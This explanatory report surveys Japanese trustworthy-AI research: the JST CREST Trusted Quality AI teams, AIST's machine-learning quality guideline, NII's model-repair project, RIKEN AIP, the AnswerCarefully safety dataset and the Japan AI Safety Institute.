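# Japan's CREST Trusted Quality AI programme and its place in Japanese AI safety research

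## What the CREST programme funds and what it means by trusted AI

"Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems" (the Trusted Quality AI area, for short) is a Japanese research programme on the reliability and safety of artificial intelligence. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, opened it in 2020 as a "research area" within CREST, JST's scheme for team research. The programme funds twelve university and institute teams, whose subjects range from fake video and surgical robots to the mathematics of causal inference. The last teams finish in March 2028.

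JST designed the area two years before ChatGPT was released. At the time, concerns about AI centred on systems that classify, predict and recommend. These systems could not explain their decisions, picked up bias from their training data, and failed on unfamiliar inputs. Attention has since shifted to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. How much of the area's work applies to the safety of these models depends on what the teams do and what they mean by trust.

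### From government objective to research area

CREST began in 1995 and works from the top down. According to JST's *What is CREST?*, the education and science ministry (MEXT) first defines a "strategic objective", a research priority that it expects to have a large effect on the economy and daily life. JST then creates a research area to serve that objective and appoints a research supervisor, who selects proposals with the help of advisers, follows the projects and evaluates them at the end. The researchers stay at their own institutions, so JST calls the result a virtual institute. The supervisor can also adjust the plans of selected projects, according to JST's *About our programs*, which proved useful once chatbots arrived.

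MEXT set "Trusted AI" as the objective behind this area in 2020. The objective draws on the AI Strategy 2019 and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a government innovation council adopted in March 2019. *関係府省庁におけるＡＩ関連指針・原則・ガイドライン等の策定状況* (2020), a Cabinet Office overview of ministries' AI guidelines, lists seven such principles: human-centredness, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency.

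Principles like these give engineers little to work on. MEXT's *Trusted AI* turns them into three research goals: new technologies that overcome the limits of current AI, technologies that ensure the reliability and safety of AI systems, and technologies that ensure the reliability of data and support decision making and consensus building. The last goal goes well beyond what "AI safety" usually covers, since it includes forged media and online deliberation, where AI may cause the problem, help solve it, or both.

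Two JST programmes serve the objective. The CREST area, under Akiko Aizawa, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), funds teams. JST's *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI* describes its sister area, which belongs to the PRESTO scheme for individual researchers and is supervised by Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University. PRESTO grants are small, at 30 to 40 million yen over at most three and a half years according to JST, and leave room for more unusual ideas. For example, Satoshi Nishida used brain scans of about 60 people to study why they judge AI-generated images more harshly. JST's *研究課題別事後評価結果* calls the project extremely challenging and original.

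Both areas are part of the AIP Project, a programme for AI, big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity that MEXT launched in fiscal 2016. JST runs its share through the AIP Network Laboratory, a group of JST-funded research areas, and the research institute RIKEN runs the rest through its AIP centre.

### Twelve teams

Aizawa and the advisers chose the teams in three annual rounds, from 2020 to 2022. JST's *「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), the area's submission to its evaluators, lists 128 applications and 12 awards, a success rate of 9%. Each project lasts five and a half years. The first five began in October 2020, and the last three end in March 2028. Each team could receive up to 300 million yen before overheads. As of November 2024, the total cost of the twelve projects, including planned spending, was 3,729 million yen.

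The selection rules pushed applicants away from narrow engineering. JST's *Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems*, the 2022 call for proposals, asked them to go beyond "some discrete technological aspect of AI system reliability" and recommended bringing in people from ethics, law and philosophy. Aizawa sorts the resulting teams under four headings:

| Heading | Team leader, institution at selection | Subject | Million yen |
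|---|---|---|---|
| Social problems | Isao Echizen, NII | Detecting and neutralising fake media | 321 |
| | Takayuki Ito, Kyoto | AI agents that help large groups reach agreement | 387 |
| | Hisashi Kashima, Kyoto | Combining the work of crowds and AI | 288 |
| Human-AI cooperation | Masataka Goto, AIST | Music recommendation that users can explore and steer | 307 |
| | Seiji Yamada, NII | Correcting people's trust in AI | 308 |
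| | Kensaku Mori, Nagoya | Medical robots that express uncertainty | 302 |
| Principles | Kentaro Inui, Tohoku | AI that explains its judgements in language | 304 |
| | Mahito Sugiyama, NII | Joining machine learning to symbolic reasoning | 298 |
| | Shohei Shimizu, Shiga | Inferring cause and effect from data | 296 |
| Platforms | Ichiro Takeuchi, Nagoya | Statistical tests for AI findings | 307 |
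| | Shinya Takamaeda, Tokyo | Energy-saving machine learning spread over many devices | 310 |
| | Atsushi Shimada, Kyushu | Analysing how students learn | 298 |

(The amounts are rounded and add up to slightly less than the total.)

The teams differ greatly in how close their work is to practical use. Echizen's team licenses SYNTHETIQ VISION, a detector of fake face video, to companies. Goto's runs Kiite World, a public music site where listeners can see the recommender's internal state and change how it behaves. Sugiyama's work is mostly theory about how to break large tables of numbers into parts that a person can interpret. However, a system from the same team took first and third place in a 2023 contest on adding logical rules to object recognition for self-driving cars.

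### Testing what a neural network has found

Takeuchi's project best shows what a mathematical guarantee for an AI system can look like and what its limits are. When a neural network flags something in data, such as a suspicious region, an anomaly or a cluster, a doctor or engineer wants to know whether the finding is real or noise. Statisticians answer such questions with a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if only noise were at work, and customarily use a threshold of 5%. A p-value keeps that meaning only if the researcher fixed the hypothesis before looking at the data, but here the hypothesis comes from the network's analysis of that data.

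As a toy example of the problem, suppose an image consists of twenty patches of pure noise, with each patch's brightness drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the researcher chooses one patch in advance and tests whether it is unusually bright, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty. If an algorithm picks the brightest patch and the researcher tests that one, the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, because the brightest of twenty patches nearly always looks bright.

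Selective inference, the method that Takeuchi's team builds on, calculates how often noise would produce a patch this bright, counting only the cases in which the algorithm would have picked the same patch. Suppose the brightest patch scores 2.4 and the runner-up 2.2. The ordinary p-value is 0.008, which looks convincing. But the algorithm picks this patch only when it scores above 2.2, so the relevant p-value is the chance of exceeding 2.4 given a score above 2.2. That is 0.0082 divided by 0.0139, or 0.59, which is not convincing. If the brightest patch had scored 4.0, the same calculation would give 0.002, and the finding would still be convincing.

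For a deep network, nobody can write the condition "would have picked the same patch" in one line. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, works it out for the Vision Transformer, a widely used type of image model. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and weighs them against one another. The weights yield an attention map, which shows which patches the model weighted most heavily, and people readily take this map as an explanation of the model's decision.

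The test treats an image as true pixel intensities plus Gaussian noise, whose covariance the analyst knows or can estimate from separate data. The attention region consists of all pixels whose attention score exceeds a threshold. The null hypothesis is that the true average intensity is the same inside the region as outside it, and the test statistic z is the observed difference between the two averages, divided by its standard deviation. To get a valid p-value, the method holds everything else about the image fixed and varies only z, which leaves a single line of possible images. It runs the network along that line and records the set 𝒵 of all values of z at which the network marks exactly the same region as in the real image. Then

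p = P( |Z| > |z observed|, given that Z lies in 𝒵 ),

where Z follows a standard normal distribution. If the null hypothesis is true, this p-value falls at or below 5% exactly 5% of the time, and the same holds for any other level.

Finding 𝒵 was the hard part because attention is not piecewise linear. Earlier tests of this kind dealt with piecewise linear networks, where the boundaries of 𝒵 follow from linear equations. Shiraishi and colleagues instead search the line step by step, taking finer steps where a pixel comes close to entering or leaving the region. They prove that the error vanishes as the search gets finer and wider, provided one knows how fast the attention scores can change. In practice, their program estimates that speed by rules of thumb, which they concede may not hold for every complex transformer.

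Shiraishi and colleagues simulated images of pure noise, with 1,000 images for each setting, using four image sizes and four network sizes. They then tested the attention regions at the 5% level. The ordinary test and a permutation test both raised too many false alarms. The selective test kept false alarms within the 5% limit, as the theory predicts, and so did a Bonferroni correction, the standard method of requiring stronger evidence when many hypotheses are possible. When the images contained a real bright area, the selective test detected it far more often than the Bonferroni correction did.

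They then used brain scans, 939 with a tumour and 941 without. In one scan with a tumour, both the ordinary and the selective p-values were close to zero. In one without, the ordinary p-value was again close to zero, a false alarm, while the selective one was 0.801. The remaining test images followed the same pattern. This evidence is weaker than that from the simulations, because a healthy brain also has lighter and darker parts, so the null hypothesis may be false even without a tumour. A small p-value means that the highlighted region really differs in brightness from the rest of the image. It does not show whether the diagnosis is correct or whether the model reached it because of that region, which a doctor would also want to know.

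The approach has spread quickly since. According to JST, the team has extended the tests to other architectures, including the diffusion models that generate images, with a tool modelled on automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute a network's gradients. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the field, cites the team's tests for graph neural networks and for whole feature-selection pipelines, the steps analysts use to decide which variables matter. *si4onnx* (2025) presents a Python package for running such tests on deep-learning models, and *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends the approach to procedures that sort data into groups. The most general work so far is *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026), which aims to derive tests automatically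 for a broad class of algorithms instead of working one out by hand for each. The team also tries out its ways of assessing reliability on the project's AI system for diagnosing malignant lymphoma from tissue images.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The selection rules called for every applicant to define trust for the proposed project and say how to measure it, and the answers diverged. One team's idea of what makes AI trusted is statistical significance. Takamaeda's team lists privacy, fairness, automatic adaptation to changing conditions and low energy use, which are all properties of a machine that don't depend on what its user believes.

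By November 2023, the area's advisers were complaining that some projects did not show what they meant by trusted AI. To settle the matter, Aizawa put team leaders and advisers into mixed groups at two meetings in 2024. JST recounts that at the first meeting, some teams spoke only of performance requirements and did not distinguish the person who trusts from the system that person relies on, so the participants talked past one another.

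Toshikazu Fukushima, a fellow at JST's in-house think tank, resolved the problem by distinguishing trustworthiness from trust. Fukushima defined trustworthiness as a quality of the AI system for which there is objective evidence, and trust as a person's subjective judgement, often made without any evidence. A person may therefore rely on a system that is not trustworthy, or ignore one that is. Many of the teams found this distinction easy to accept, and JST reports that some that had aimed only at quality assurance began to rethink their goals.

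Yamada's project at NII is about this gap. Its system, which JST's *Trusted quality AI systems* calls "trust calibration AI", monitors the choices a person makes while working with an AI and infers from them whether the person over-trusts or under-trusts it. For example, a radiologist reading chest X-rays with an AI assistant over-trusts it by repeatedly accepting its readings on a kind of image where it often errs, and under-trusts it by overruling it on images where it is more accurate than the radiologist. In either case, the system gives a "calibration cue", a stimulus that prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist still makes the decision, and the assistant's accuracy does not change.

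By early 2025 the team had equations for over-trust, under-trust and reliance, and an almost complete prototype for chest X-rays that could run a simple demonstration. The team had not yet shown that calibration cues improve diagnoses. A system can correct a person's trust only if it has a fair estimate of how reliable the AI is on the case at hand.

Aizawa argues in the submission that the separation should not be taken too far, because trust in infrastructure such as sensor networks or teaching platforms sometimes depends mainly on whether the system meets its performance requirements. This is a reasonable defence of the teams under the "platforms" heading, but it also makes it easier for them to keep treating trust as a question of quality.

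### ChatGPT and the interim evaluation

ChatGPT was released in late 2022, just after the last three teams had started. Aizawa asked all teams to check their yearly plans against the state of the art, and guided those whose subject had changed. Ito's team used the new language models in its discussion agents. Kashima's team added projects in which a person works with a language model as a partner.

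Inui's team made the most interesting change of direction. It had set out to build systems that explain their judgements as people do, by combining deep learning with formal logic, and it continued that work with a prototype called Neural DTS. But it also began to study how large language models store facts about the world, what individual blocks of the network do, and whether the reasoning that a prompt elicits matches the reasoning inside the model. If the two differ, a fluent explanation may be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, and the team's original goal becomes harder to reach. This work is close to interpretability research, the part of AI safety that tries to understand a model's internal workings.

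In 2025, JST's interim evaluation of the whole area, *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, rated it "excellent" (優れている). The evaluators praised the quick response to generative AI and counted 530 refereed international papers and 128 awards. Nearly every team had made software or data public. The evaluators singled out Ito's platform, on which Afghan citizens described their situation as American forces left Kabul in August 2021. In later trials in Afghanistan and Indonesia, Ito's team found that ethnic prejudice and anxiety between groups fell when an AI agent moderated the discussion and rose without one.

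The evaluators' criticism is better evidence than paper counts of whether the area has a common subject. They found too little cooperation between the teams, which they attributed partly to the pandemic. They also noted that, even after the discussions of 2024, some participants still believed that better AI quality would by itself produce trusted AI. They advised bringing in sociologists, policy officials and specialists in machine-learning quality assurance, and strengthening the area's presence abroad, where attempts to find French and American partners had failed. They also wanted the teams to publish, along with each technique, the definition of trust behind it, the conditions under which it works and the limits of what it guarantees. Takeuchi's tests already nearly meet that demand, because their assumptions are part of the theorem. The demand is much harder to meet for a platform meant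 to improve group decisions.

The reviews of individual teams reached similar conclusions. In October 2023, Aizawa and the advisers assessed the five teams of 2020 without outside evaluators, according to JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果*. They were pleased with the research, but told Ito's team to work out how to judge objectively whether a consensus is "better", and Mori's team to find a measure that connects uncertainty in medical images with doctors' trust in the robot. They told Inui's team to link its two lines of work more closely and pay attention to AI safety. The five projects were due to end in March 2026, but no final evaluation appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the teams did what the reviewers asked.

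## AIST's quality guideline and the Engineerable AI project

When the evaluators told the Trusted Quality AI area to bring in specialists in machine-learning quality assurance, Japan already had two sizeable groups of them. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, publishes a guideline on machine-learning quality management, which means setting quality goals for a product that contains machine learning and controlling data, training and testing to meet them. JST itself funded Engineerable AI, a project that developed ways to repair particular errors in a trained network. Both efforts start from a product and the harm it could do, and include little discussion of what trust means.

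AIST's quality guideline and the Engineerable AI project both respond to the difficulty of checking a neural network against a specification. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so testers can check whether the program meets its specification, but a neural network derives its rules from data. Yutaka Oiwa's *AIエージェント時代の品質と安全* (2026), a talk by the AIST researcher responsible for AI safety, describes deep learning as the spread of systems whose logic nobody built. Oiwa argues that this has changed both the nature of bugs and the reason software works.

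### Three layers of quality

AIST set up a committee on machine learning quality in 2018, with quality managers and AI developers from more than ten companies. It has met almost weekly since, according to Oiwa's *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026). NII helped to organise it, and NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial research, commissioned the work. AIST (2025) dates the first edition of the committee's guideline to June 2020. The fourth, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第4版* (2023), appeared in December 2023. Companies adopt the guideline voluntarily, and can write its requirements into a contract, plan development around them, or cite them when declaring that a product is good enough.

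The guideline divides quality into three layers. "Quality in use" is what the whole product must deliver to its users, such as a car that does not hit obstacles. "External quality" is what the product needs from its machine-learning component, such as correct recognition of objects in all expected weather. "Internal quality" covers the properties that developers can work on directly, such as whether the training images include that weather. The committee concedes that no single number can always measure external quality, so developers improve it indirectly by raising internal quality.

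There are five external qualities: risk avoidance, performance, fairness, privacy and security. Risk avoidance has seven "AI safety levels" (AISL), from 0 to 4, with 0.1 and 0.2 in between for minor harms that industrial safety standards ignore. For injuries, the level depends on how bad the harm could be and whether a person could prevent it:

| Worst harm | Nobody can prevent it | A supervisor can prevent it | A person must always confirm or act |
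|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Safety standard first | Safety standard first | Safety standard first |
| Lasting disability | Safety standard first | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | Safety standard first | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |

"Safety standard first" means the company must begin with IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, or its industry's equivalent. If the standard assigns a safety level from 1 to 4, the company uses that number as the AISL.

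### The method applied to a pedestrian detector

A slow delivery robot, for example, might drive on pavements and detect pedestrians with a camera. If the company's risk analysis concludes that the robot could at worst cause a serious injury, and that a remote operator can stop it in time, the table gives AISL 1. A pedestrian detector in a car, where a mistake can kill, would always have to go through the safety standard first.

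The company can lower the requirement by adding a safeguard, such as a conventional program that stops the robot whenever a laser scanner registers anything too close, whatever the detector's output. If established methods can assure the quality of that program, the detector's level drops one step, to AISL 0.2. The rest of this example leaves the scanner out.

The other qualities have simpler scales. Performance is at level 2 if the customer's contract makes a certain detection rate a condition of acceptance, and at level 1 if the rate is only a target. Privacy matters because the training images show identifiable people. It is at level 1 if the law requires protective processing of the data, and at level 2 if the company must also take technical measures against re-identification. Security has no levels of its own. The company assesses possible attacks, such as a printed pattern that hides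 its wearer from the detector, and protects the other four qualities against them.

The robot should detect wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians. The guideline treats such cases as risk avoidance rather than fairness, because a developer could equalise detection rates by making the better one worse, which would be absurd here. The detector must work for the full variety of people the robot encounters.

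The levels then determine how much work goes into each of 14 internal qualities, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Internal qualities | Work on the robot's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and data design | Analysis of the problem, analysis of conditions of use, data design | List hazards and conditions, and choose the combinations that the data must include |
| Datasets | Coverage, uniformity, validity, fitness for particular external qualities | Check that each combination has enough images and correct labels |
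| Model | Correctness, stability, fitness for particular external qualities | Fix the pass mark before testing, then test on new and altered images |
| Software | Reliability of the program, other reliability | Check memory use, timing and security |
| Operation | Monitoring and records, maintenance of quality | Log what happens on the street and retest after every update |

Most of these qualities have three requirement levels. AISL 0.1 calls for at least level 1, AISL 0.2 for level 2 and AISL 1 for level 3. In the analysis of conditions of use, for example, level 1 requires examining and recording the main causes of poor quality. Level 2 requires a systematic risk analysis. Level 3 adds a search of earlier work on similar products and a method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it.

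Data design is the most mathematical step. The developer describes the robot's surroundings by attributes, such as weather, light and type of pedestrian, each with several possible values, and rules out combinations the robot need not handle. The guideline's example is snow in Tokyo, which a product can ignore in summer but not in winter. Without this step, nobody could tell later whether missing data is an oversight.

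The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The committee therefore borrowed a method from software testing and covered every pair of values rather than every full combination. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 pairs of values, so only 720 cases remain. One image covers many of these cases. For example, a picture of a child on a rainy night covers "child and rain", "child and night" and "rain and night". But a dataset can contain all three pairs in separate pictures and still have no picture of a child on a rainy night. At level 3, the developer therefore has to justify the choice of criterion and may need to cover triples, which would number 7,680 in this example.

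Coverage and uniformity conflict even when the list of cases is well chosen. Coverage means that each case has enough data, and uniformity means that cases appear in the data as often as they do in reality. If an event occurs once in a million images and training needs 100 examples of it, a uniform dataset would need 100 million images. Developers of safety-critical products therefore include rare cases more often than they occur in reality, although this can make the model worse at common ones. A shop forecasting sales, by contrast, would do better to keep its one or two snowy days a year at their natural frequency.

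These steps produce records of the risk analysis, the reasons for choosing attributes, the labelling rules, the pass marks and the test results. The committee sees such records as the purpose of quality management, because they let a company explain afterwards why it considered the product good enough. They also settle who is responsible for what. If a customer supplies the data and accepts any model that reaches a given accuracy on it, the customer is responsible for whether the data suits the product.

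The guideline has two weaknesses. First, its levels mostly prescribe work rather than results. A company that meets every level 3 requirement has good evidence that it was diligent, but it can't calculate from that how often its detector will miss a pedestrian. Takeuchi's statistical tests are at the other extreme, giving an exact guarantee about a very narrow question. Second, the guideline is least useful for high-risk systems. The committee left the extra requirements for AISL 2 to future work. It set no criteria for AISL 3 and 4, and advised developers to redesign the system so that less depends on machine learning. The advice is sensible, but without criteria the guideline can't by itself justify using a neural network where many lives are at stake.

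### From classifiers to bought-in models

The guideline has had some influence outside AIST. The AI Quality Management Initiative, an industry consortium that AIST founded in December 2024, says the guideline project contributed to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety. The consortium, which began work in April 2025, helps companies deal with new rules such as the EU's AI Act and gives them a joint voice in standardisation, since Japan had no industry association for AI businesses. AIST also teaches the method to practitioners, and its *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026) announces three courses and a summer camp for the year, with sessions on generative AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a government-backed body that develops methods for evaluating AI safety, devotes an appendix of its *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) to the guideline's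 fourth edition.

AIST had to extend the method to cover generative AI. It published a separate guideline for this in 2025, and then one for multimodal AI, meaning systems that handle several kinds of data. The multimodal work was part of a NEDO project on AI safety that ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"*. NEDO's *２０２５年度実施方針* places the project within BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme for putting research to use. On 28 May 2026, NEDO, AIST, the companies Citadel AI and Corpy & Co., and the University of the Ryukyus presented the results. Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), a summary of their press release, lists the multimodal guideline, a practical guide to generative AI, and methods for evaluating safety in healthcare and daily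 life.

*マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) mainly covers systems that take in text and still images and produce text, such as an assistant for inspecting bridges. People often disagree about which part of a picture matters and which words fit it, so the right answer is uncertain. The guideline therefore sets graded requirements for how well a system links words to images. It also calls for test data that separates claims the picture supports from claims it doesn't.

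The larger change is that the guideline treats the model as a component from an outside supplier, because most companies buy access to a general-purpose model and can't inspect its training. The company controls quality through the software around the model, for example by adding reliable documents to the prompt and filtering the output. It also records the version of every component so that it can trace faults later. This is practical for a company that wants a dependable inspection assistant, but the first edition doesn't cover security and excludes agents, which are systems that act repeatedly on their own and change things in the outside world.

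### Repairing a trained network

The AIST guideline helps developers detect a dangerous mistake in a model, but correcting only that mistake is difficult. The usual remedy is to collect more examples of it and retrain. Retraining changes millions of parameters, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and may cause what software engineers call a regression, in this case errors on images that the network used to get right.

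Fuyuki Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher at NII, led the Engineerable AI project, which worked on this problem from January 2021 to March 2025 under JST's Mirai programme. JST's *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems* explains that the project merged three feasibility studies and brought together machine-learning and software engineering researchers. It focused on applications in driving and medicine. In *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, Ishikawa (2023) contrasted the project with explainable AI. An explanation may show which part of an image led to a cancer diagnosis, but he wanted techniques that let engineers act on what they learn. He also argued that an average such as "at least 85% correct" is not enough for safety, because some errors matter much more than others.

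Model repair, the project's main technique, changes a small, chosen set of a trained network's parameters to remove particular errors without causing new ones. It begins by ranking the errors. Together with car makers and safety experts, the team worked out what each kind of confusion could lead to on the road. NII's *自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, a poster about the project, gives two examples:

| Confusion | Situation | Hazard | Risk level | Error rate | Acceptable? |
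|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian taken for a motorcyclist | Pedestrian ahead of the car | The car hits the pedestrian without braking | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| Motorcyclist taken for a pedestrian | Vehicle close behind | The car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind | 3 | 35% | No |

A hypothetical example shows why the ranking matters. Suppose retraining cuts the second error rate from 35% to 20% but raises the first from 4% to 14%. The plain average of the two improves from 19.5% to 17%. But if each rate is multiplied by its risk level, the total rises from 125 to 130, because the first error, which affects pedestrians, has the higher risk level.

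The next step is to find the parameters responsible. In ordinary software, "fault localisation" narrows a bug down to suspicious lines of code, typically those that run more in failed tests than in successful ones. The project adapted this idea to networks, and according to the poster, it leaves a few dozen parameters at most to adjust. A search program then tries new values for these parameters and keeps the rest fixed. Finally, the engineers check whether the target error has become rarer and whether other errors have become more common.

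The project produced two main variants of the technique. DistrRep is for networks with several kinds of dangerous error. It looks for a separate repair for each kind, then merges the repairs, giving priority to the riskier errors. NeuRecover, which NII developed with Fujitsu, is meant to prevent regressions. It compares the network with earlier versions saved during training to decide which parameters to change. For instance, if an earlier version recognised a pedestrian that the current one misses, the differences between the two are a clue to what went wrong.

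The evidence for both is encouraging but limited. NII's *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception* (2023) reports that DistrRep could repair several kinds of error together, which was difficult with existing techniques. The team used a prototype benchmark of 12 confusions at three risk levels, which people from the car industry helped define. In 2022, NII and Fujitsu tested regression-controlled repair on an AI application for social security and found it effective. By the end of the project, the driving benchmark had 16 measures. JST's final report, *機械学習を用いたシステムの高品質化・実用化を加速する "Engineerable AI"技術の開発*, states that repair improved more than half of them while meeting the necessary performance constraints.

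The medical work instead built human knowledge into networks that learn from few examples. One method needed only about 100 training cases. According to the final report, the medical team's AI missed fewer than half as many cases of rare, atypical lesions in two major cancers as conventional AI did.

These are proofs of concept, and the final report does not describe a repaired network in a production car. An improvement on 16 known measures doesn't show that the network has become safer in situations the benchmark leaves out. The project has published its repair tools, so other engineers can try them on their own networks.

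### Where the efforts meet the CREST area

The NII team cites AIST's guideline as one of several documents that require developers to assess risks individually. Model repair complements the guideline by giving developers a way to address the risks they find. Hironori Washizaki of Waseda University led the group that tried to connect these steps, from analysing requirements and risks to repair and monitoring.

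Washizaki also advised the Trusted Quality AI area, so the area had direct access to this way of thinking. The evaluators still asked for more specialists in quality assurance. This suggests that one adviser was not enough, since an adviser can comment on a team's plans but can't do its testing.

The teams could contribute much in return. The AIST committee considered explainable AI too immature to make it a general requirement, and Inui's and Takeuchi's teams are working on this problem. Yamada's research on over-trust bears on the guideline's table. The delivery robot reaches AISL 1 only because an operator can stop it in time. An operator who has watched it drive safely for months may stop paying attention, and then the lower level is no longer justified. A company relying on human supervision would therefore need evidence about the supervisor as well as the detector.

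### When nobody can list the errors

Both methods assume a defined task whose errors people can list in advance. The fourth edition is written mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. It explicitly excludes problems for which the developer can't supply correct answers, such as building a game-playing program stronger than its makers.

General-purpose models fit this assumption poorly because their users keep finding new tasks for them. Oiwa's *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤* (2026) describes how development has changed. Under the 2020 guideline, developers built data and models to match a specification. By 2025 they were using foundation models, which are large models trained for many purposes, and adding guardrails that match a specification because the models themselves do not.

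The fourth edition contains a good argument against relying on guardrails and testing alone. When a developer reuses someone else's trained model, the committee considers it difficult to manage quality adequately by testing samples of the model's behaviour without analysing the training data. Companies that buy access to a frontier model are usually in this position. Guardrails can still make a narrow product, such as an inspection assistant, safer because the company knows what the assistant should and shouldn't write. They are less convincing for an agent with broad access to a company's computers, where a harmful action may consist of many steps that each look harmless.

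Model repair has a similar problem. A customer who can only use a model over the internet can't change its parameters. The model's developer can, but would need to know which errors to rank and which abilities to check for regressions. The driving benchmark used 16 measures for this. No such list could be complete for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and plans its own work. The final report describes the driving result as an "alignment process" for safety, which is true in a narrow sense, because engineers brought a classifier's errors into line with requirements that experts had written down. Alignment research on frontier models also has to deal with behaviour that no written requirement covers.

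## RIKEN AIP, NII and the Japan AI Safety Institute

J-AISI evaluates general-purpose models for the Japanese government, but it has about 30 staff and does little research of its own. Most of its expertise comes from five partner bodies: AIST, NII, RIKEN, the communications research institute NICT, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which houses J-AISI. AIST, NII and RIKEN also have researchers in the Trusted Quality AI area, but this does not necessarily mean that the area's results reach the government.

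### RIKEN AIP and imperfect data

RIKEN founded its AIP centre in 2016 as its part of the AIP Project. The centre is best known for theory, especially its director Masashi Sugiyama's work on learning from data with missing or wrong labels. In its guideline, AIST tells developers to check their data for such defects. Researchers in Sugiyama's field study what developers can still prove when better data does not exist.

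For example, a hospital may have records of confirmed patients and a much larger pile of records that nobody has labelled. It wants to know how often a classifier raises a false alarm, but has no confirmed healthy people to test it on. If π is the share of people who have the disease, then

share of all records flagged = π × (share of sick people flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of healthy people flagged).

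Suppose π is 20%, and the classifier flags 90% of confirmed patients and 26% of all records. Sick people account for 18 of those 26 percentage points. The other 8 come from healthy people, who make up 80% of the total, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. The same subtraction works for the error score that training minimises, so developers can also train a classifier this way. But the result depends heavily on π. If only 10% of people have the disease, the same figures imply a false-alarm rate of 19%. The method also goes wrong if the confirmed patients are untypical, for instance because doctors mostly confirm severe cases.

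AIP also studies AI's effects on society, including privacy and ethics. Hiromi Arai, who leads a unit at AIP, collaborates with Hisashi Kashima's Trusted Quality AI team, according to JST. The team's plan covers ethical questions that affect whether society will accept systems combining human and AI work.

### NII and the AnswerCarefully dataset

NII has closer ties to the area. It employs the supervisor, Akiko Aizawa, and employed three of the twelve team leaders when JST selected them. It also runs a research centre for large language models, which trains a family of Japanese models called LLM-jp. Satoshi Sekine, a professor at the centre, describes its safety group in a 2025 talk, *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い*. The group's online workspace has 316 members. He joined RIKEN AIP in 2017 to lead a language-technology team, moved into language-model safety at NII,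 and is now also a deputy director of J-AISI.

The group's best-known product is AnswerCarefully, a set of risky questions in Japanese with safe model answers. The second version, released in September 2024, has 1,800 pairs, all written by people from scratch, without templates. The writers' first rule was to include nothing harmful or inappropriate in an answer, and their second was to make it useful where possible. The answer to a request for torture methods, for instance, is a one-sentence refusal.

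The group adapted the categories of an earlier dataset, Do-Not-Answer, to decide which questions to write. It settled on five types of risk, divided into 12 kinds of harm and then 56 narrower ones. It added forms of discrimination that matter in Japan, such as prejudice based on a person's birthplace, schooling or family. Other questions concern paid dating with minors and the "it's me" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble.

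Sekine illustrates the effect of training with one question asking for extremely cruel ways to kill someone. The original LLM-jp model replied "of course" and listed ten. After training on 244 safety examples, it refused in one sentence. A version trained on 900 examples also refused and explained that it could not describe harmful and dangerous acts.

In a larger test, the group trained an LLM-jp model with 172 billion parameters on AnswerCarefully, weighted sixteenfold, and on 68,000 synthetic safety examples. Sekine reports that human graders found the model much safer and more useful than GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a good result for a public research model, but the other two models date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison also does not separate the effect of AnswerCarefully from that of the synthetic examples.

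The dataset can also serve as a test, since the group set aside 336 questions, six for each of the 56 categories. This is enough for a rough overall score: if a model answers all 336 safely, its true failure rate on such questions is probably below 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level. But a model that answers all six questions in one category safely could still fail on up to 39% of questions in that category. The test also doesn't measure whether a model refuses too much, so the group plans to add harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones.

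### What J-AISI has produced

Japan began work on international rules for generative AI at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. After Britain and the United States announced safety institutes that autumn, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered a Japanese one, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute. It opened in February 2024. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) lists twelve ministries and agencies that take part in its work, besides the five partners, which signed a cooperation agreement in August 2024. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

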